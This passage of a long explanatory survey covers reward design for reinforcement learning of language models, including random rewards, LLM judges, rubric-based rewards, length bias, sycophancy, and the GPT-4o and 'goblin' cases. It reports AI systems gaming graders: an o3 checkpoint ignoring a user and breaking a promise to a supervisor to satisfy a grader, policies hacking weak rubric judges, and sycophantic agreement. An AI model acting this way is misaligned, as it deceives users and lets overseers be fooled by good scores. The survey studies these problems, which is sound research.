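Some loopholes do little harm. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, passed a noticeable share of wrong programs. Training with these tests inflated the reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other tasks stayed the same, and the policy didn't produce more of the wrong programs over 800 steps.

An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend checking a sample of the policy's own answers with a more reliable judge as training proceeds, much as researchers track a gold reward model. They also caution that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on math.

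### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when rewards were assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse.

The researchers' explanation is based on GRPO's limit on how much each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the token's probability in either direction, a token with a probability of 90% can fall to the lower limit of 72% but can never reach the upper limit of 108%. For likely tokens, the limit therefore restricts some decreases in probability but no increases. Random increases and decreases no longer cancel out, so the policy does more of what it already tended to do.

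One such tendency in this Qwen model was to reason by writing code, and its answers were more accurate when it did. The share of responses in which it reasoned in code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary by one of the researchers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggested instead that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. On problems published after Qwen's release, neither model did so. The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training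 unstable, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model.

Memorization explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but probably not every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used coin tosses to decide the rewards and replaced the questions with random tokens. The results differed sharply with and without a math instruction alongside the tokens. This pattern appeared in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the instruction brings out a skill the model already has and that some random updates reinforce that skill.

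A higher benchmark score after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the checker. A comparison run with random rewards and a test on new problems can distinguish new ability from behavior the model already had.

### Policies that pursue the grader's approval

Training on a checker can also affect behavior on other tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which models trained on open reward hacking behaved worse on prompts unlike those in training. The proposed explanation is that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task. Developers can partly offset the effect by bringing the instructions closer to what the grader rewards.

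Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this goal directly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. Reward hacking is different because it doesn't require such beliefs. A policy can skip difficult tests out of habit. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 ignored the user's request after writing in its reasoning that it should satisfy the grader.

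Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, however, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. A model may also recognize a grader's preference in the prompt as a test. The researchers therefore changed the beliefs through training. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although they couldn't complete the task without it. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise:

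| o3 checkpoint | Belief: grader rewards completion | Belief: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it predicted the grader would favor. On 14 coding tests with harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later checkpoints also sided with the grader more, while their preferences between other authorities changed little. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

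The team also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. On a choice between two coding styles, the two copies differed by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

More training on the same rewards may not remove reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a policy that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves the same way as one that pursues the developers' goal, so both earn the same reward. High scores on a safety test are also ambiguous, because a reward-seeking model may be behaving safely only to score well.

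### The share of compute, and the tasks that remain

Reinforcement learning has grown from a small final step to the largest part of training at some companies. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. In these estimates, the share used for pretraining fell from 67% to 7% between early 2024 and late 2026, while the share used for reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%.

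Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model released in October 2026. GPU-hours somewhat overstate the computation used in reinforcement learning, because the policy spends much of its training time generating responses, which uses the processors less fully. These figures also include training with learned rewards, so the share that relies on programmed checks is unknown.

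Programs still can't grade open-ended help or the quality of writing. DeepSeek reported that it could not build a dependable reward for some tasks, such as writing. It relied on human-labeled examples for those tasks and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. For such tasks, developers either train a scalar reward model on comparisons or have a language model check the response against a rubric, as in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

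## From 2025: reward models that write out their reasoning and apply rubrics

A language model can grade work that no program can check, because it can follow written instructions about what to look for. Anthropic relied on this in December 2022 for Constitutional AI, which replaced human comparisons for harmlessness with AI-generated ones. The researchers wrote a list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. For each pair of responses, a program picked a principle at random and asked a language model, as a multiple-choice question, which response fitted it better. The probabilities that the model gave to the answers "(A)" and "(B)" became the label. If it gives A 60% and B 30%, with the rest on other words, rescaling makes the label q = 67% for A. The loss for the reward model is then

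loss = −q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A)

This loss is lowest at a score gap of 0.69, where the Bradley-Terry formula also predicts 67%. A single AI label can therefore express uncertainty, unlike a single human choice. When the researchers had the model reason before answering, its probabilities were usually near 0% or 100%. Training went better when they limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

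The labels trained an ordinary scalar reward model, and the policy received only that model's scores. Later work used the judging model's output directly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human experts chose the same answer in 85% of the pairs where both named a winner, while two people agreed in 81%. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Lunjun Zhang and colleagues asked a language model whether a math solution's answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

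### From a written judgment to a number

A judging prompt usually contains the user's request, one or more responses, the criteria, and the format for the verdict. The judge, a language model, writes a critique of each response and ends with a verdict, which is either a score or the name of the better response. A program extracts the verdict as the reward. The critique still matters because a language model computes each token from the text before it, so a mistake the judge has described in the critique can change the verdict.

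Whole-number scores are coarse and can leave every response in a GRPO group tied. Token probabilities give finer rewards. If a judge puts 72% probability on "Yes" and 8% on "No", the reward is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. If it puts 50% on a score of 7, 40% on 8 and 10% on 9, the reward is the weighted average, 7.6. These probabilities depend on the critique the judge happened to write, so developers often average over several critiques.

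Developers can use a general-purpose language model as the judge or train a judge with reinforcement learning. During this training, the judge is the policy, and it reads a pair of responses from a preference dataset and writes a critique and a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the recorded label and 0 otherwise. The labels serve as an existing reward function for the judge, as an answer key does for a policy that solves math problems, and nobody has to label the critiques.

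The judge therefore also learns the labels' mistakes and biases. It can also be right by luck far more often than a policy solving math problems. If a judge guesses and 8 of its 16 verdicts on a pair are right, GRPO gives each of those 8 a signal of +1, even if none of the critiques mentions the fault that decided the label.

### Self-written principles and repeated votes

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the reward model DeepSeek-GRM. Given a request and any number of responses, the model writes principles suited to that request, critiques the responses against those principles, and scores each response from 1 to 10.

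The principles affected accuracy in a preliminary experiment. On RewardBench's Chat Hard items, Google's Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with only those GPT-4o principles that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. The team used the correct labels to select them, which an unaided judge couldn't do, so 68.0% indicates what good principles could achieve. GPT-4o did not score higher with its own unselected principles.

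The team trained Gemma-2-27B in two stages. First, the model imitated sampled judgments whose verdicts matched the labels. The team left out items as too easy if every sampled judgment was right. For hard items, the team also sampled judgments with the right answer revealed in the prompt, but some of the resulting critiques contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. The model's reward was +1 if it scored the response labeled best strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise.

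Because the judge writes different principles each time, sampling it repeatedly brings in different considerations. DeepSeek's team shuffled the responses before each sample and added up the scores. If response A gets 7, 8 and 6 in three samples and response B gets 7, 6 and 6, two samples are ties, but A wins by 21 to 19. With 32 samples, the total can take 289 values instead of 10. The team also trained a scalar "meta" reward model to predict whether a judgment was correct, and counted only the half of the samples it rated highest. The table gives average scores across four benchmark results:

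| Judgments sampled | All votes counted | Best-rated half counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain came from the first eight samples. Without this training, the same base model improved as a judge by only 0.6 points with eight samples. Without self-written principles, the trained judge reached 68.0 with eight samples. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-weight judge did about as well as one judgment from a 671-billion-weight model trained the same way.

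Even with the extra computation of 32 samples and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2 on PPE's correctness items, below the 66.7 of a scalar reward model trained from the same base on compatible data. On RMB, a broader benchmark, DeepSeek-GRM scored 70.3 and the scalar model 57.9. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM only on benchmarks and left training a policy with it to future work.

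### Judges that reason, and whether their reasons are right

Two other projects from 2025 trained judges on preference labels in a similar way. RM-R1, by Xiusi Chen and colleagues, first classifies the task. For a chat request, it writes a rubric and applies it. For a math or coding problem, it writes its own solution and compares the responses with it. J1, from Meta, presents each pair of responses in both orders during training and can withhold the reward unless both verdicts are right, so the judge gains nothing from favoring whichever response comes first.

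*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared RM-R1 with scalar models on seven benchmarks. RM-R1 with 7 billion weights averaged 57.6%, while an older Skywork scalar model with 8 billion weights averaged 68.7%. With 32 billion weights, RM-R1 reached 70.4%, close to the 71.8% of a scalar model with 70 billion weights. Written reasoning seems to help only when the model is fairly capable.

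The Alibaba team also checked whether judges reach correct verdicts for the right reasons. In one example, a person preferred one account of the French Revolution because the other contained historical errors. The judge chose the same account, praising its structure, but called both factually correct. On a set of human-labeled pairs, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a version of RM-R1 with 7 billion weights. Judges rarely showed this mismatch on solutions to math problems.

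"Flawed" here means that the critique didn't match the main arguments in a person's critique, so a judge with a different but valid reason could count as wrong. The researchers checked 49 critiques by hand and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 92% correctly when it made this comparison, but only 73% when asked directly whether a critique was sound.

They then added agreement with people's reasons to the judge's reward. For output in a valid format, the reward is

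R = 0 if the verdict is wrong

R = 1 + λ × m if the verdict is right

Here m is 1 if the judge's critique matches the human one well enough and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. The match is measured by an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's points that match the person's and the share of the person's points that the judge covers, with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a person makes three main points and the judge makes four, of which two match. Half of the judge's points and two thirds of the person's match, so F1 is 0.57 and the judge gets the bonus. Rewarding only the share of the person's points covered would encourage the judge to list every possible complaint.

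Human critiques are expensive, so a second reward model learned to predict the bonus for pairs that had a label but no critique. It had to be updated continually because its accuracy fell as the judge's writing changed during training.

With the bonus, the 7-billion-weight judge averaged 63.4% across the seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without it. (The paper reports 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The difference was larger when the judges picked among eight programs written by a small reasoning model. The bonus-trained judge's picks passed the tests 86.0% of the time and the other judge's 75.0%, which was below the 77.1% for a single attempt. Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with each judge for 100 steps. On average, four language models preferred the responses of the policy trained with the bonus-trained judge in 52% of comparisons and those of the other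 policy in 39%, with the rest tied. The preferred policy wrote shorter responses, so length doesn't explain its advantage.

### Rules and rubrics

Instead of leaving the criteria to the judge, developers can write them down. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI broke its safety policy into statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a brief apology" or "judges the user". A language model estimated the probability p_i that each statement was true, and the total reward was

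R = helpfulness score + Σ w_i p_i

The helpfulness score came from an ordinary reward model. OpenAI fitted the weights w_i on artificial examples so that ideal responses ranked above worse ones. On a measure combining safe answers to dangerous requests with willingness to answer harmless ones, the resulting model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety comparisons. If the safety policy changes, developers can rewrite the statements instead of collecting new comparisons.

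OpenAI's rules applied to broad types of request. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own rubric. They had a strong language model read a reference answer and write 7 to 20 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share it meets:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

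where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, this reduces to the answer check used in math training.

One question in their medical data concerns a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (a unit of amount) for full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast is risky. Here are five of the criteria in simplified form, with the weights that the team assigned to each category, applied to three invented answers:

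| Criterion | Weight | Full 780 mEq, with calculation | 150 mEq, with reasons | Only "150 mEq" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes | yes |
| Explains the partial correction | 0.7 | no | yes | no |
| Describes the acidosis as severe | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | **0.33** | **0.67** | **0.26** |

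The weighted sum correctly ranks the second answer first. But it scores the answer that recommends five times the reference dose above the one that gives the correct dose without a calculation, because showing a calculation can make up for a dangerous conclusion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, so that a single failure could decide the score. This version did best overall, though it is harder to see how the judge chose a score.

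The team trained 7-billion-weight policies and tested them on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

| What the judge used to give its 1–10 score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
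| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Using either a rubric or a reference answer improved on plain scoring by about eight points, and using a rubric based on a reference answer improved on it by twelve. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than one list of generic criteria for all prompts. The exact weights mattered little. In another comparison, dropping the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

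GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main evaluation, so part of the gain may come from the policy learning to write what that model rates highly. This is less of a concern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where the rubric-trained policy did about 7% better, in relative terms, than the one trained on plain scores.

Large developers have adopted the approach. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) compared its own responses against written rubrics to produce rewards for open-ended tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) used a generative reward model for general tasks, with a separate rubric for each prompt. Work in 2026 also combines rubrics with programmed checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study that found that combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics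 for open questions worked better than using either alone. Other researchers add rubrics to math training to penalize faulty steps that an answer check would miss.

### Meeting the letter of a rubric

A policy can also learn to satisfy the judge without satisfying the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical and science questions. They trained policies with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had three frontier models from different companies grade the same responses by the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly met according to the training judge that all three frontier models rejected.

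With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end most of what the policy was newly rewarded for was spurious. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion weights, showed the same growth under the weak judge on medical questions. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

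The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, illustrated here with the bicarbonate rubric. A judge may give credit when a response meets only half of a compound criterion, such as by stating a dose but not the time over which to give it. It may credit something the response only implies, such as a warning about overcorrection when the response says to begin with a small dose. Or it may accept a related statement in place of the required one, such as general advice about treating acidosis. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

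A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training, frontier models preferred the trained policy only when they graded by the rubric. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original model. Most criteria reward the presence of some content, so the policy improved mainly at including content. Its responses became longer and made more claims, but they were less factually accurate, relevant and concise. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while keeping the requirements that the original rubric was meant to express.

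Grading with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then computed how much less probable the same answers were under the policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write what the rubric requires without seeing it. Under the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked. The training reward, however, kept rising almost to the end.

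### Order, self-preference and cost

Model judges have biases that rubrics don't address. In Lianmin Zheng's 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on only 65% of pairs of similar answers when their order was swapped. Developers can shuffle the order, or ask once in each order, which doubles the number of model calls. GPT-4 also favored its own answers by about 10 percentage points more than people did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 favored its own by about 25 points more, but the data were too limited to establish that models prefer their own work.

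*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Its examples of bias include higher scores for long responses, flattery, and responses that vouch for their own quality. In GRPO, a bonus that every response in a group receives cancels out, so a judge that overrated all of a policy's responses by the same amount would do no harm. But if the judge gives a bonus for a feature that only some responses have, such as a closing claim to have covered everything, the bonus doesn't cancel out, and training makes that feature more common.

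Written judgments also take far more computation than scalar scores. Gunjal's team sampled 16 responses per prompt, and its rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so checking each criterion separately would take 120 judgments per prompt. Scoring each response once against the whole rubric takes 16. Mahmoud's team notes that developers often choose weak judges because they cost less to run. Good rubrics partly make up for a judge's weakness, and in Gunjal's experiments the smallest judges gained the most from them.

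### Judging what experts find hard to judge

The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use as a judge. This matters most for work whose quality only experts can assess, such as research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested language models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored them for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only preferences that researchers were highly confident in and that reflected a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. It estimates that another researcher would agree with 77% of the resulting labels. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. Guessing on 92 independent pairs would score between 40% and 60% about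 95% of the time, so even this result is hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post at the forum LessWrong objected that researchers spent too little time on each proposal, about ten minutes by the commenter's estimate, and that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Models may therefore be able to judge proposals better than they did in the test. The labels also reflect only what researchers expected to be good research, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

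Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. A policy trained on these judgments could raise its reward by following the wording of the question closely, even if experienced researchers thought the proposed work less worthwhile.

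## 2023 to 2026: learned biases, with two cases from ChatGPT

A comparison records which response won but not why, so a reward model learns to reward any feature that winning responses tend to share. Suppose raters choose answers that explain a step clearly. Explaining takes space, so the longer answer wins 60% of the time. A reward model that always scores the longer answer 0.41 higher predicts this rate. Length is also easier to detect than a clear explanation. When the reward model misses the explanation, length still helps predict the winner, so the model learns to reward length to some extent. The policy can then raise its reward by padding an answer without explaining anything.

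### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of long answers to questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by users' votes (Stack), and artificially generated conversations (RLCD). They fitted a reward model to each set, then used PPO to train a policy with 7 billion weights against that reward model.

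| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length as the reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

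To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer responses.

The last row comes from policies that never used a learned reward model. Their reward was

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. A response of 117 tokens earns 0.75, whatever it contains. These policies did about as well as the ones trained on human or artificial preferences. The judges were language models, which may favor long answers themselves, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged only 118 tokens, while simply taking the longest of eight samples gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy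 had to add description to reach the target.

Longer responses won only slightly more often in the data, yet the rewards correlated strongly with length. During training, the reward models' confidence stayed low on most comparisons. It was high mainly where the longer response had won, and most of the high-confidence mistakes occurred where the shorter one had won.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether human comparisons encourage it, using 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted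 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-weight reward model trained on the same data. All else being equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being preferred.

The team then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive response that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the team had used another reward model to pick each agreeing response from 4,096 samples. Crowdworkers also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions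 got harder. They were judging someone else's conversation and couldn't look anything up, so they probably erred because they didn't know which answer was true.

When responses were optimized against this reward model, they repeated users' mistakes less often with best-of-n sampling but more often over the course of Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

### What raters like and what fitting adds

A reward model's bias can come from the raters' own taste or from an error in fitting the model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated the two using pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on the same public dataset scored them. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature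 and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so the reward models favored features that people slightly disliked.

The source of the bias differed by feature. When only one of two responses in the training data was a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the reward models' preferences about lists in the new pairs mostly matched people's. When only one response used jargon, raters had chosen it just 54.4% of the time. But in the new pairs for jargon, and in those for vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time. The reward models favored the sycophantic version about as often as people did. People chose it about 50% of the time, while language models used as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

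Even a small bias in the raters can grow when a policy trains on the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive this from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. In the simplest case, every response that agrees with a user's false belief scores Δ higher than every response that corrects it. Then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

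If raters choose the agreeing response in 52.5% of comparisons, the fitted gap Δ is 0.1. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of 2.7, so a policy that agreed 20% of the time now agrees 40% of the time.

When scores vary within each group, whether weak optimization moves a policy toward agreement or correction depends on the gap between their average scores. Correction can have the higher average even if agreement wins more often. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time against nine possible corrections and 1% of the time against an excellent tenth one, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average correction scores 0.09 higher.

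Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each of many questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made a policy more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

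Preference data is not the only source of sycophancy. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints from the training of 30 open models. They placed an answer in the conversation and had a user object to it without new evidence. In most of the models, the tendency to give in appeared before imitation training or any training on preferences. In OLMo-3 7B, a contrary opinion raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points soon after instruction data was added. Later training strengthened the tendency in some models and weakened it in others, but largely determined which questions a model gave in on.

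### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. ChatGPT's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals with different weights, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes concerned memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

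A new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. In an invented example, the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-feedback reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the primary reward is weighted 80% and the user-feedback reward 20%, the candid answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.66, but with weights of 60% and 40% the flattering one does, 0.72 to 0.68.

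People who press the thumbs buttons are rating answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes the learned reward favor sycophantic answers more than independent raters' judgments would, because users with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it.

OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between responses and usage, so the results probably had the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. OpenAI released the update despite these reports because the user results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

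By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even if user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions.

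### The goblins

The second case began with a reward that OpenAI had designed itself. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more common. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. A single goblin in a metaphor was harmless, but the tic became more common with later models.

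OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher.

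This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in responses written without them. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training, with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded. The same network weights produce both kinds of response, so making a word more probable in one setting can make it more probable in others.

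Developers often train a model to imitate responses that earlier models wrote. Some of the playful responses that mentioned goblins, which had earned high rewards, entered this training data, and models trained on it mentioned goblins even more often. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also spread.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its imitation data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbade mentioning goblins, pigeons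 and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request.

GPT-4o's bias came from something users did like, at least when they rated the responses. The goblins didn't require any user preference, because the in-house reward favored them by accident. Restoring the old model ended GPT-4o's problem in about a day, but removing the Nerdy personality didn't remove what later models had already learned from the data. OpenAI's usual tests didn't detect either bias, and both were found because people noticed something odd while using the model.

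### Audits by matched pairs

OpenAI's comparison of responses with and without goblins doesn't fully isolate the effect of the word, because a response with a goblin may also be more playful. A stricter audit compares pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. Language models can write such pairs, but rewriting also introduces unintended changes, such as smoother wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite each response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two versions because both had been rewritten by the model.

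*DynaCF* (2026) applies the idea to individual training comparisons. It rewrites the chosen response in a plainer style and measures how much its score lead over the rejected one changes. If removing the headings and bold type reduces the lead from 1.2 to −0.3, the chosen response had scored higher because of its style.

Auditors can also vary the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compares prompts that differ only in demographic cues irrelevant to the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning made responses more helpful but more dependent on these cues, partly because the reward model's scores also depended on them. Some differences in free-form answers did not show up in multiple-choice tests.

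These audits find only the features that someone thinks to test, and few people would have thought to test for mentions of goblins. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose explanations of why one response scored higher than another. It then checked whether the reward rose when the feature named in each explanation was added to the lower-scoring response, and fell when that feature was removed from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. More than half still failed, so a proposed bias needs checking before anyone tries to correct it.

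### Removing a bias without reversing it

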